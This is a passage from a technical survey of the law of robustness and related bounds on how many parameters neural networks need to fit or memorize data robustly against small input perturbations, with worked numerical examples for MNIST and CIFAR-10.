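No lower bound of this kind could hold without noise. If every label equals the first coordinate of the input, the function f(x) = x₁ fits any number of examples with L = 1, and it belongs to a linear family with only d parameters. The proof uses the noise in its first step, since fitting noiseless labels doesn't require matching anything random.

The amount of noise also matters, which is easy to miss when one remembers the law as "nd parameters". For an exact fit, ε equals σ², so the condition on the number of parameters is

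$$p\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\sigma^2\,nd}{L^2}.$$

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabeled. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a random 3.3% of them are flipped, σ² = 4 × 0.033 × 0.967, or about 0.13. For n = 60,000, d = 784 and L = 1, this noise level gives about 6 million parameters instead of 47 million, and σ² = 0.01 gives 470,000.

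A model whose training error stays at σ² has a margin of zero, so the law does not constrain it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could therefore avoid the need for a large model. They also believe that some version of the law may hold without noise. It would have to account for how training algorithms behave, since a small family of functions may well contain a smooth one that fits the data.

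### Bounded weights

The net in the third step is finite only because the parameters are bounded. Some bound is necessary because a single real parameter has infinitely many digits, so it could encode a position in an arbitrarily long list of smooth functions.

Bubeck and Sellke show how to exploit this even with a three-layer network. Their construction divides the sphere into 2^d regions according to the signs of the coordinates. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the regions with +1 and −1. For each labeling, a function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) matches the labels except in thin strips near the boundaries. One parameter selects the function. If n is at most 2^d/100, nearly all the training points lie in regions of their own, and some value of the parameter gives a function that matches at least three quarters of n random labels. With p = 1, d = 30 and n of about 10 million,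 √(nd/p) is about 18,000, while d^(3/2) is about 164.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the parameter ranges up to 2^(2^d), whose logarithm is of order 2^d, which is larger than n. The network also needs an activation (the fixed function that each neuron applies) so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke say they cannot describe it explicitly. The example is a good reason to keep the assumption in the theorem, but it probably shouldn't lead us to expect ordinary networks to violate the law.

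*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* proved the conjectured rate for two-layer networks with bounded weights. For deeper networks, its lower bound shrinks exponentially with the number of layers D, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's loses only a factor of √D. Neither result settled the original conjecture, which allowed two-layer networks to have weights of any size.

In July 2026, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* proved the conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for piecewise-linear activations. The most common is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A two-layer ReLU network computes a function that is linear except at folds. Each neuron contributes one fold, along a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, and crossing it changes the slope by an amount that depends on the neuron's weights. If the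 function is nowhere steeper than L, this change is at most 2L. Two neurons with huge weights can cancel each other's folds only if both fold along the same surface, and then a single neuron can replace them. So any smooth network of this type has an equivalent with moderate weights, however large the original weights were, and a finite net covers these equivalent networks.

The bound therefore depends on the number of distinct folds, so adding redundant neurons does not relax it. The same paper constructs a ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits well-separated points with a constant L, so a smooth fit needs on the order of one neuron per data point.

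The argument doesn't carry over to smooth activations, which have no fold at which to read off the weights. Two smooth neurons with nearly identical inputs and huge, opposite output weights can add up to a function that changes slowly. The conjecture is still partly open for general activations.

### Inputs that do not concentrate

Isoperimetry provides the factor d in the law. It holds for suitably scaled Gaussian inputs and for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, but it may not hold for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke relax it in two ways. First, the inputs may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, under a condition on the curvature, and the surface's dimension then replaces d. Second, the inputs may come from several clusters, each of which satisfies isoperimetry. This is closer to image data with several classes, but it requires many examples per cluster, because otherwise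 a function with a different constant value on each cluster could match some of the noise. With the theorem's constants, ten clusters require about 740,000 examples, even for the largest possible margin and a 5% chance of failure.

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption altogether and allow any distribution of inputs within distance 1 of the origin, in any norm. In that case f(x) can vary by an amount of order L, instead of L/√d. If we put this into the second step of the proof and leave the rest unchanged, the factor d disappears and the bound becomes

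$$L\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}.$$

Contrary to what Wu and colleagues say, this does not validate the conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for weights of moderate size, because the conjecture is √(n/k) for k neurons, while the new bound is √(n/p) for p parameters. With n = 60,000, d = 784 and 6,000 neurons, the conjecture gives √10, or about 3.2. The network has about 4.7 million parameters, so the new bound gives about 0.11, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. The argument that the new bound is tight also treats k and p as interchangeable, since it cites a two-layer construction whose Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/k).

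The √(n/p) bound also can never force the Lipschitz constant to grow with n or d. As noted above, any fit below the noise level takes at least about nε² parameters, so ε√(n/p) is at most a constant, up to logarithms, for any such fit. Wu and colleagues suggest that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit to general data, but a weak lower bound is not evidence that a small model can succeed. For inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, the original law rules out a smooth fit with p of order n when the margin is constant.

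Some distributions fall between these two cases because they concentrate, but less sharply than isoperimetry requires. Peter studies inputs for which the probability that f(x) deviates from its average by at least t falls off like e^(−t) instead of e^(−t²). Suitably scaled log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, have this property up to a factor that grows slowly with d. One example is a vector of independent Laplace coordinates, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. For general log-concave inputs, the lower bound on L is weaker by a factor of √(log d), but a proof of the KLS conjecture in convex geometry, announced in October 2026, removes this factor.

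The rate √(nd/p) survives under this weaker assumption, but only if p times the logarithmic factor is at most 61n. With n = 60,000, that is about 3.7 million, so p itself can be at most about 950,000 even when the logarithmic factor is as small as the theorem allows. This excludes the 47 million parameters at which the law would permit L = 1. For larger models, the proven bound is of order

$$L\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\,\frac{n\sqrt d}{p}.$$

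A constant L then requires only about n√d parameters, or 1.7 million in this example. Bubeck and Sellke had already noted that a bound of this form follows from weaker concentration. Peter shows that the full rate holds for smaller models but fails for larger ones with some log-concave inputs. The example of failure needs a model complexity more than 2^28 (about 270 million) times n, so it is still unknown which rate applies to models of practical size. The claim that smoothness requires d times as many parameters therefore depends on how sharply the inputs concentrate, and for heavier tails the proven factor is only √d.

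### A bound that does not depend on size

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound without any p in it. For inputs within distance 1 of the origin in d ≥ 3 dimensions, any function that fits below the noise level by ε has

$$L\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\,n^{1/d}.$$

The reason is that n points spread as evenly as possible in a d-dimensional ball are only about n^(−1/d) apart. If noise gives neighbouring points different labels, a function that matches them has to rise or fall by a fixed amount over that distance. The proof compares training error with test error. No function has a test error below σ², so a function with a training error of at most σ² − ε has a gap of at least ε between the two. For functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, the gap is typically no more than order L/n^(1/d), however many parameters the functions have. Wu and colleagues also show that if the n points are n^(−1/d)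 apart, a function with L of at most 2n^(1/d) fits every label.

They describe this result as a curse of big data, since the bound grows with n. The growth is extremely slow in high dimensions. With a million examples and d = 784,

$$n^{1/d}=10^{6/784}\approx 1.02.$$

Raising n^(1/d) from 1 to 2 would take 2^784 examples, or about 10^236. The theorem also divides n^(1/d) by a constant above 96 and multiplies it by at most ε/8, so for these numbers it requires only that L be at least about 0.001. In ten dimensions, a million examples give n^(1/d) of about 4, so crowding can matter for data with few coordinates, or for images if their effective dimension is that low. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on fewer examples, or padding the inputs with extra coordinates, may help robustness. For inputs with hundreds of effective dimensions, the bound gives no reason to do either.

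### Other losses

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Bubeck and Sellke proved their main theorem for squared error and sketched an extension to other losses. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, adapt the proof itself. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ and measures the gap at y between φ and its tangent at the prediction ŷ:

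$$D_\varphi(y,\hat y)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(\hat y)-\langle\nabla\varphi(\hat y),\,y-\hat y\rangle.$$

Choosing φ(y) = ‖y‖² gives squared error, and choosing φ(y) = Σ y_j log y_j gives cross-entropy. These losses have in common that the best possible prediction is the average label given the input. The noise level therefore still makes sense as the expected loss of that prediction, and the loss of any other prediction splits into the same kinds of terms as in the first step of the proof. The rest of the argument goes through, including for models with several outputs. For K outputs the bound is

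$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

With ten classes, this bound is ten times weaker than the bound for one output, so for a given L it requires one hundredth as many parameters.

For cross-entropy, Das and colleagues assume that every label has at least some fixed probability at every input. Even a clear photograph of a cat would need some chance of carrying each of the other labels, which is a much stronger assumption than that a few images are mislabeled. The general theorem also divides the bound by the rate at which the gradient of φ can change over the model's predictions. For cross-entropy, this rate is 1 over the smallest probability that the model assigns to any class. If a network gives some class a probability of 0.001, the bound shrinks by a factor of 1,000. Networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly routinely make such confident predictions,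 so the general theorem is weakest for them. Das and colleagues derive a stronger bound for cross-entropy separately.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and would be false for the average slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data even though its average squared slope is exponentially small, because nearly all of its variation is in regions where random inputs almost never fall. So if a model has too few parameters, any fit below the noise level is steep somewhere, but not necessarily near likely inputs.

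Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. If p is well below nd and the margin is constant, no function in the family fits the noisy labels smoothly. If p is above nd, a smooth fit may exist, but the same family usually contains steep fits too. For example, shrinking every bump to a radius of 0.001 raises L to at least 1,000 without changing the number of parameters or the training error. The fit that training finds depends on the algorithm and the type of model. Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues (2023) found that models with a random, fixed first layer stay sensitive to small input changes at any number of parameters, even when the law permits a smooth fit, while a different class of models becomes robust once p reaches about nd. Even a smooth fit may predict badly, as the original bumps do.

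## Parameters needed for robustness on the training points and on unseen inputs

Bubeck and Sellke's threshold of about nd parameters applies to smooth fits of noisy labels, and von Berg and colleagues find the same threshold for classifiers that fit noisy labels and keep a large average distance to their decision boundary. But a classifier can withstand attacks on its training points without being smooth everywhere else, and clean labels may be easier to fit than noisy ones. For clean data whose two classes lie a fixed distance apart, Li and colleagues find that about nd parameters are enough for zero robust training error, while low robust test error can require a number exponential in d.

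The parameter counts depend on the attack radius r relative to the gap between the classes. Let 2h be the smallest distance between two differently labelled points, and let ρ = r/h, which must be below 1. The ℓ∞ distances that Yang and colleagues measured give ρ of about 0.27 for MNIST and 0.29 for CIFAR-10 at the usual attack sizes.

### VC dimension

Most of the lower bounds use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how many arbitrary labels a family of classifiers can fit. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them +1 and −1, some classifier in the family gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane can split three points in all 8 possible ways, unless the points lie in a row, but they cannot split any set of four points in all 16 ways. Lines in the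 plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

The VC dimension of ReLU networks with p parameters is at most of order p², so a family of networks that can fit any labels on n points needs at least about √n parameters. According to Kim and colleagues, a construction by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) achieves this number up to logarithmic factors. For n = 60,000, √n is about 245, far below the 121,000 parameters of Zhang and colleagues' two-layer network.

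The √n networks use fewer parameters by having each one encode many labels, so the saving is smaller than it sounds. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points, so the parameters together must hold at least n bits. With 245 parameters, that is about 245 bits each, while networks usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer.

### A robust fit with about nd parameters

Li and colleagues build their robust fit out of bumps, as Bubeck and Sellke did, but they make each bump from ReLU neurons. For each training point x_i with the label +1, a small subnetwork approximates

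$$\psi_i(x)=\frac{1}{1+C\,\|x-x_i\|^{2m}},$$

where C and m are constants. The aim is for ψ_i to exceed 3/4 within distance r of x_i and to stay below 1/(2n) beyond distance 2h − r. An adversary who starts from a negative training point can never get closer than 2h − r to a positive one. So the sum of all the bumps is above 3/4 throughout the ball around every positive training point, and below n/(2n) = 1/2 throughout the ball around every negative one. Subtracting 5/8 from the sum gives a function with the correct sign in every ball.

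A large enough power m makes the bumps fall off as steeply as they need to. The two conditions require (2h − r)/r, raised to the power 2m, to be at least about 16n. If r is half of h, this ratio is 3, and for n = 60,000 the power m = 7 is enough. A ReLU network can't compute squares, powers and reciprocals exactly, since its output is piecewise linear, but it can approximate them accurately with few neurons. Most of the parameters are used to compute the squared distance, which has d terms. Up to logarithmic factors, each bump needs about d parameters, and all the bumps together need about nd.

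The theorem holds for every ρ below 1/2 but gives no guarantee for inputs away from the training points. The network in the proof predicts −1 everywhere except near the positive training points, so it could perform as badly on new inputs as the original sum of bumps.

### The lower bound of √(nd)

Li and colleagues also state that at least about √(nd) parameters are necessary. They rely on a result in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) that a family able to fit any n separated points robustly has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Since the VC dimension of a family with p parameters is at most of order p², p must be at least of order √(nd).

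Kim and colleagues give a version of the argument that makes the factor d easy to see. Take the d points at distance 1 from the origin along each coordinate axis, and give them any labels y₁, …, y_d. Then place one training point with label +1 at (y₁, …, y_d) and another with label −1 at the opposite vector. These two training points are 2√d apart, so h = √d.

An axis point labelled +1 agrees with the positive training point in one coordinate and differs from it by 1 in each of the other d − 1, so they are √(d − 1) apart. An axis point labelled −1 is the same distance from the negative training point. If r is at least √(d − 1), a robust fit of the two training points must therefore give all d axis points their chosen labels. Moving the two training points produces every possible labelling, so a family that can robustly fit any two points shatters d points. The same argument with n/2 pairs,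 placed far apart, shows that a family that can robustly fit any n points shatters nd/2 points.

The argument needs ρ to be at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9994 for d = 784. The perturbation balls of opposite classes then almost touch. Li and colleagues present √(nd) as a lower bound in the same setting as their upper bound, where ρ is below 1/2, but the proof doesn't reach that far. For smaller ρ, Kim and colleagues can use only about 1/(1 − ρ²) of the axes, and the bound becomes

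$$p\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

At ρ = 1/2 and n = 60,000, this is about 283 parameters, instead of the 6,859 that √(nd) gives for MNIST. The two bounds from 2022 were therefore less closely matched than they seemed, since one holds for moderate attacks and the other for attacks near the largest possible size.

### Where robustness is free and where it costs

In October 2025, Kim and colleagues gave upper and lower bounds for every ρ between 0 and 1, in the ℓ2 norm. Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, while Kim and colleagues mainly count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros, and add the other count for comparison. The choice makes a large difference for strong attacks. For n = 60,000 and d = 784, and again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their formulas give these numbers:

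| Ratio ρ | Nonzero weights: enough | Nonzero weights: necessary | All entries: enough | All entries: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,000 | 245 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 11,000 | 245 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 470,000 | 246 | 3.7 million | 7,200 |
| 0.5 | 12 million | 283 | 2.3 billion | 155,000 |

When ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), robustness requires no more parameters than an ordinary fit, up to logarithmic factors. Both need about √n parameters, plus about d to read the input. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, this limit on ρ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The usual MNIST attack has a ratio about two million times larger, measured in ℓ∞, and the limit in that norm is even smaller. The result therefore applies only to attacks much smaller than those used in experiments.

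The networks that need no extra parameters for robustness turn each input into a whole number. They project the data onto about log n dimensions, divide that space into a grid, and number the cells. The rest of the network memorizes the label for each number, using the same method as for an ordinary fit. If ρ is small enough, every perturbation ball fits inside one cell, so the adversary can't change the number.

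For somewhat larger ρ, up to 1/(5√d), or 0.007 here, some balls cross the borders between cells. Kim and colleagues therefore memorize the points in groups, each with its own shifted grid, so that the balls of the current group stay inside their cells. The number of parameters rises from √n towards n as ρ grows. Because a ReLU network is continuous and can't jump at a border, this construction is wrong on a fraction of some balls. This fraction can be made arbitrarily small but not zero. An adversary could find these errors, so the second row of the table is not robust memorization in the worst-case sense. Kim and colleagues note that neurons with a discontinuous threshold would remove them.

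Beyond that, robustness requires more dimensions. Projecting from d dimensions to m shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d), while the perturbation balls keep their radius. To keep balls of different classes apart, m must be at least a constant times ρ²d. The network then carries m numbers through about n layers while it checks them against the training points. Each layer has about m² weights, of which only about m are nonzero. With m ≈ ρ²d, the network has about nd²ρ⁴ weights in total, of which about ndρ² are nonzero.

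The new upper bound, with parameters counted as Li and colleagues count them, is ρ² times theirs and also covers ratios above 1/2. At ρ = 0.1, it is 100 times smaller. But for any fixed ρ it still grows like nd, while the proven minimum number of nonzero weights is only of order √n. At ρ = 0.5, the number needed is between 283 and 12 million, up to constants and logarithms. Nobody has shown that robust memorization at moderate ρ needs on the order of nd parameters. The law of robustness doesn't settle this, because a memorizing network can be arbitrarily steep between the balls.

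### How wide the network must be

The lower bound on all entries is larger because it includes a bound on the width of the first layer. Kim and colleagues prove it with a dataset made up of the origin, which has one label, and the d axis points, which have the other. Here h = 1/2 and r = ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons passes on only m weighted sums of the input, so the network gives two inputs the same output if they differ in a direction that leaves all m sums unchanged. These directions form a subspace of at least d − m dimensions, and at least one axis point always lies within √(m/d) of it.

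The adversary can move the origin and an axis point by ρ/2 each, which changes the difference between them by up to ρ. If ρ exceeds √(m/d), where m is the number of first-layer neurons, the adversary can make the first layer produce the same output for both inputs. The network then gives them the same label, although they belong to different classes. Preventing this takes at least ρ²d first-layer neurons, or 196 for ρ = 0.5 and d = 784. Each neuron has d incoming weights, so at that width the layer's weight matrix has about ρ²d² entries. Many of those entries could be zero, so the result doesn't give the same bound on the number of nonzero weights. It also assumes that n is larger than d.

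*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that networks narrower than d can robustly memorize any n separated points, at a radius that doesn't shrink with n, if their width grows like log n. It also shows that this growth is necessary. The result doesn't conflict with Kim and colleagues' bound, because its sufficient condition lets the radius depend on d and roughly requires ρ to be below 1/√d, or 0.036 for MNIST. In that range, ρ²d is less than 1, so the bound requires only one neuron. At a fixed ρ, logarithmic width is not enough once d is large compared with log n.

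Egosi and colleagues also concluded that networks of constant width, including the √n construction of Vardi and colleagues, can't be optimally robust. The largest radius that a network of width k can guarantee, relative to the distance between the classes, falls at least as fast as n^(−2/k). But the constant in front is 2,416, so for width 12, the width of Vardi and colleagues' construction, the bound excludes no radius below h until n exceeds about 10²². The bound establishes how robustness scales with n for narrow networks, but Kim and colleagues' bound on the first layer is more useful for any dataset of realistic size.

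### A robust classifier for every possible input

More parameters help with the training points, but the 2019 work on the convergence of adversarial training already remarked that extra capacity seemed to have much less effect on robust generalization. One possible explanation is that no classifier could be robust on new inputs, but Yang and colleagues' distance formula rules this out for separated classes. Li and colleagues use a variant of it. If A and B are the sets of all possible inputs with labels +1 and −1, at least 2h apart, their function is

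$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}.$$

This function equals 1 on A and −1 on B. It has the same sign as Yang and colleagues' formula everywhere, so its robust test error is also zero for every r below h. The denominator is at least 2h, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/h.

A network doesn't have to match f\* exactly. After an attack of size r = ρh, f\* is still at least 1 − ρ on the positive side and at most −(1 − ρ) on the negative side. A network that stays within less than 1 − ρ of f\* everywhere therefore has the right sign at every attacked input. Approximating a general Lipschitz function to this accuracy means, in effect, dividing the unit cube into small cells and storing a value for each. Li and colleagues show that about

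$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,h}\right)^{d}$$

parameters are enough. With h = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and d = 101, this is 20¹⁰¹, or about 10¹³¹.

That number is an upper bound, and a better-designed network might need far fewer parameters. If A and B can be any separated sets, though, no design can do much better in general, because some of these sets need exponentially many parameters even without an adversary. Li and colleagues point out that this result would make real images hard to classify even without an adversary, yet networks of ordinary size classify them well. They therefore look for data that are hard to classify only when there is an adversary.

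### Linearly separable classes that need an exponentially large network

Their example works in any dimension, and we use d = 101 here. Let h = 0.1, so the classes must be at least 0.2 apart in ℓ∞, which is close to the 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured between the classes of CIFAR-10. If each of the first 100 coordinates can be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, they form a grid of N = 5¹⁰⁰ points, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

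Each grid point then gets an arbitrary label φ of +1 or −1. Its last coordinate is 1/2 + η if the label is +1 and 1/2 − η if it is −1, where η is a small positive number no larger than r. Two points with different labels differ by at least 0.2 in one of the first 100 coordinates, so the classes are as far apart as required. They are also linearly separable, because checking whether the last coordinate exceeds 1/2 classifies every point correctly.

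An adversary can put any of these inputs exactly on the surface by moving the last coordinate by η, and a robust network must still give the right label there. The last coordinate is always 1/2 on the surface, so the network has to compute the label, and so the value of φ at that grid point, from the first 100 coordinates.

Suppose that for every labelling φ there is a robust network with at most M parameters and no errors. These networks may have different architectures, but one larger architecture, with M − 1 hidden layers of M neurons and about M³ parameters, can represent all of them. With suitable weights, it can produce any labelling of the N points on the surface, so its VC dimension is at least N.

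The same conclusion holds, with a smaller constant, if each network may fail on 10% of the inputs. It then gets at least 0.9N grid points right for every φ. Li and colleagues consider sets of V = N/2 grid points together with their labels, and count how many of these labelled sets the larger network can get right. Each φ contributes all the sets of size V among its 0.9N correct points. The same labelled set can come from at most 2^(N−V) different labellings φ, because it leaves the labels of only N − V points open. Dividing by the number of ways to choose V points out of N shows that at least one set of V points receives at least

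$$2^V\,\binom{0.9N}{V}\Big/\binom{N}{V}\ \ge\ \left(2\cdot\frac{0.9N-V}{N-V}\right)^{V}=1.6^{V}$$

different labellings. A set of V points has 2^V labellings in total, so the network doesn't realize all of them, but it realizes a great many.

By a standard result, a family with VC dimension v ≤ V can produce at most (eV/v)^v labellings. For v = V/10, this bound is (10e)^(V/10), or about 1.39^V, which is less than 1.6^V. The VC dimension must therefore exceed V/10 = N/20, or about 4 × 10⁶⁸.

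It remains to convert this into parameters. The larger network has about M³ parameters, so its VC dimension is at most of order M⁶, and M must be at least of order N^(1/6). In general, Li and colleagues obtain

$$p\ \gtrsim\ \left(\frac{1}{2h}\right)^{(d-1)/6}.$$

If the network is smaller than this, its robust test error exceeds a fixed constant for some labelling φ. The constant is 10% if all the inputs are equally likely. The bound holds for arbitrarily small r, because η can shrink with r. It also holds in the ℓ2 norm, and for any type of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters.

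For the example, N^(1/6) is only about 4 × 10¹¹, which is within reach of a large computer. Most of the weakening in this bound comes from the imitating network, which can be avoided by using Kim and colleagues' bound of order p² on the VC dimension of all networks with at most p nonzero weights, however they are wired. The same argument then gives about √N = 5⁵⁰, or 9 × 10³⁴ parameters. For images with d = 784, even the weaker bound gives about 10⁹¹ parameters.

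### Memorizing the whole grid

The data are linearly separable, but the linear classifier uses only the last coordinate, where the gap between the classes is 2η, compared with 0.2 along the grid. Since η can't exceed r, the adversary can always erase the difference in that coordinate. If η were larger than r, the linear rule would be robust and the example would fail. The theorem therefore applies to data whose simple rule relies on a vanishingly small feature, and doesn't cover data that a linear classifier can separate by a wide margin.

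Once the adversary erases that coordinate, a problem with a one-line solution becomes one of memorizing N arbitrary labels. The lower bound of √N parameters is the same as for an ordinary fit of N training points. So the large difference between the two parameter counts in Li and colleagues' paper comes mostly from the number of points the network has to memorize, which is n in the training set and 8 × 10⁶⁹ among all possible inputs.

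The argument also requires labels that no simple rule can predict robustly. Suppose that φ is +1 exactly when the first coordinate is above 0.5. With the same grid and distances, a network with a handful of parameters is then robust for every r below 0.1, because it can check the first coordinate instead of the last. The proof shows that a hard labelling exists, and a similar counting argument shows that nearly all labellings are hard, just as nearly all long strings of digits have no short description. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether real labels resemble random ones once small features are removed. That seems unlikely for photographs of cats and dogs, since people can classify the attacked images without having memorized a label for each one.

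Even if the labels were random, too little training data would be an obstacle before too few parameters. A training set with a million examples contains about one in 10⁶⁴ of the grid points and carries no information about the labels of the others. As with Prach and Lampert's data, no learner can be robust on those other points more than about half the time, averaged over the labellings, even with unlimited parameters. A network large enough to represent the robust classifier exists, but the training data aren't enough to identify it. The theorem concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, not what training would find.

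Li and colleagues go further and conjecture that accuracy under attack drops on new inputs because practical models have limited expressive power, rather than because of limitations in existing training algorithms. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to current training methods. They measured how far test images lie from training images of other classes and found distances of at least 0.220 in CIFAR-10 and 0.812 in MNIST, well above the distance the usual attacks can move an image. They also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, and concluded that the remaining problem is how to train such networks.

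Neither argument settles the question. The exponential bound is a worst case over labellings, and Li and colleagues don't show that image labels are close to the worst case. But success on a fixed test set is weak evidence too, because a test set is finite. If all 70,000 training and test images of MNIST are separated, Li and colleagues' construction can fit them all robustly with about 55 million parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and still fail on new digits. To settle the question, one would need to know how many parameters it takes to represent a robust rule for the real distribution of images, and neither distances between images nor worst-case labels determine that number.

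### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often model them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface whose dimension k is much smaller than d. Li and colleagues cite work that compresses MNIST images from 784 dimensions to about 10. Covering such a surface takes fewer cells, so a network should be able to approximate the distance-ratio classifier with fewer parameters.

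Li and colleagues confirm this for a class of sufficiently regular manifolds. They divide the manifold into small patches, flatten each patch with a random projection, and approximate f\* on each one separately. In the ℓ∞ norm, the number of parameters is about

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{(1-\rho)\,h}\right)^{\tilde k},\qquad \tilde k \text{ of order } k\log d.$$

They summarize this bound as exponential in k, although the exponent also contains log d. The bound is much smaller than the one without a manifold, but still too large to be practical. With k = 10, d = 784, ρ = 0.5, MNIST's h of 0.37 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, the formula gives about 10¹⁴⁵ parameters, compared with 10⁵⁷⁶ without a manifold.

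The upper bound also assumes a weaker adversary, which can move an input only to other points on the manifold. Ordinary attacks on images usually move them off the manifold of natural images by adding patterns of small pixel changes that no camera would produce. Matching f\* on the manifold doesn't constrain the network off it, so its output there can be arbitrary.

There is a lower bound that is exponential in k as well. For manifolds that satisfy a condition on their curvature, some separated classes require at least about

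$$\left(\frac{1}{2h}\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\right)^{k/2}$$

parameters for low robust test error. Li and colleagues conclude that a cost exponential in k is inevitable. This is true when h is small enough, but the quantity in brackets has to exceed 1 for the bound to grow with k. For MNIST, with 2h = 0.737 and k = 10, it is about 0.15, and the bound allows a network with a single parameter. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and 2h = 0.212, the bound has an effect only if k is above about 138. The manifold result therefore leaves open whether small networks could be robust on data like MNIST. It also doesn't require linear separability, so the hard classes in this theorem need not be easy to classify without an adversary.

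### When the learner or the adversary has limited computing time

All these parameter counts concern whether a suitable network exists, regardless of how long it would take to find. In *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) asked how the count changes if the learner must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. They assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

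Garg and colleagues construct a learning task in which a learner with unlimited time needs about λ parameters to be robust, where λ sets the size of the problem. A polynomial-time learner needs many more, for example λ⁵ for ordinary accuracy and λ¹⁰ for robustness. The label depends on a long string that a pseudorandom generator produces from a short seed. A learner with unlimited time can search for the seed and store only that. A polynomial-time learner can't distinguish the string from a truly random one, so its model has to store the whole string. To make robustness require even more parameters, the task hides the input with a second, longer pseudorandom string. A model that has stored this second string can remove it and correct the adversary's changes with an error-correcting code, but without the string, the attacked input looks random.

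Limiting the adversary's computing time can instead reduce the number of parameters needed for robustness. In another task, each input includes a digitally signed copy of its label. An adversary with limited time can't forge the signature, so a model with a constant number of parameters can recover the label. An adversary with unlimited time can forge it, and the model then needs a number of parameters that can be any chosen power of λ. Garg and colleagues prove that such effects can occur in certain tasks, but leave open whether they occur in real ones.

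Their idea also applies to Li and colleagues' grid. Suppose a pseudorandom function computes the labels φ from a short seed. A network of moderate size can then be robust on all 5¹⁰⁰ points, because it can round the first 100 coordinates to the nearest grid point and compute the label from the seed. But a fast learner given a realistic number of examples cannot distinguish the labels from a random table, so it cannot find that network.

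## When low robust training error carries over to unseen inputs

Even if a network of moderate size could be robust on every input, training has to find it from n examples, and on CIFAR-10 this often fails. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that fit its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, but its test accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On MNIST, the same method left only a small gap between training and test accuracy under attack. So the size of the robust generalization gap depends on the data, and also on which functions the learner can choose from.

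### Uniform convergence and random signs

If a function is fixed before the data are drawn, its robust training error is an average of n independent terms, each with expected value equal to its robust test error, so the two errors are close when n is large. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained model, because training selects the model for its low error on the same data. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, the training and test errors are close for every function in a class at once. When it holds, the two errors are also close for the trained model, however the algorithm chose it from the class.

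Rademacher complexity measures how far a class is from having this property. Give each training example z_i = (x_i, y_i) a random sign ξ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class G of functions is the best correlation with these signs that any member can reach, averaged over the signs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(G)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\ \sup_{g\in G}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,g(z_i).$$

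A class with one member has complexity zero, since a fixed function doesn't correlate with random signs on average. If the members instead produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on the n examples, then for any draw of the signs some member equals 1 exactly where the sign is positive, and the complexity is 1/2.

For robust error, the relevant class is the robust loss class. It contains, for each model f, the function that assigns to an example (x, y) the worst loss of f within distance r of x. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply a standard bound to it. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 95%, every f in the class satisfies

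$$\text{robust test error}\ \le\ \text{robust training error}+2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\text{robust loss class})+\frac{4.1}{\sqrt n}.$$

For n = 60,000, the last term is about 0.017, so the bound depends almost entirely on the complexity. At a complexity of 1/2, the right side is at least 1, so the bound is useless.

### What an attack adds for linear classifiers

The inner maximum is easy to compute for a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. An ℓ∞ adversary shifts every coordinate by r against the sign of its weight, so

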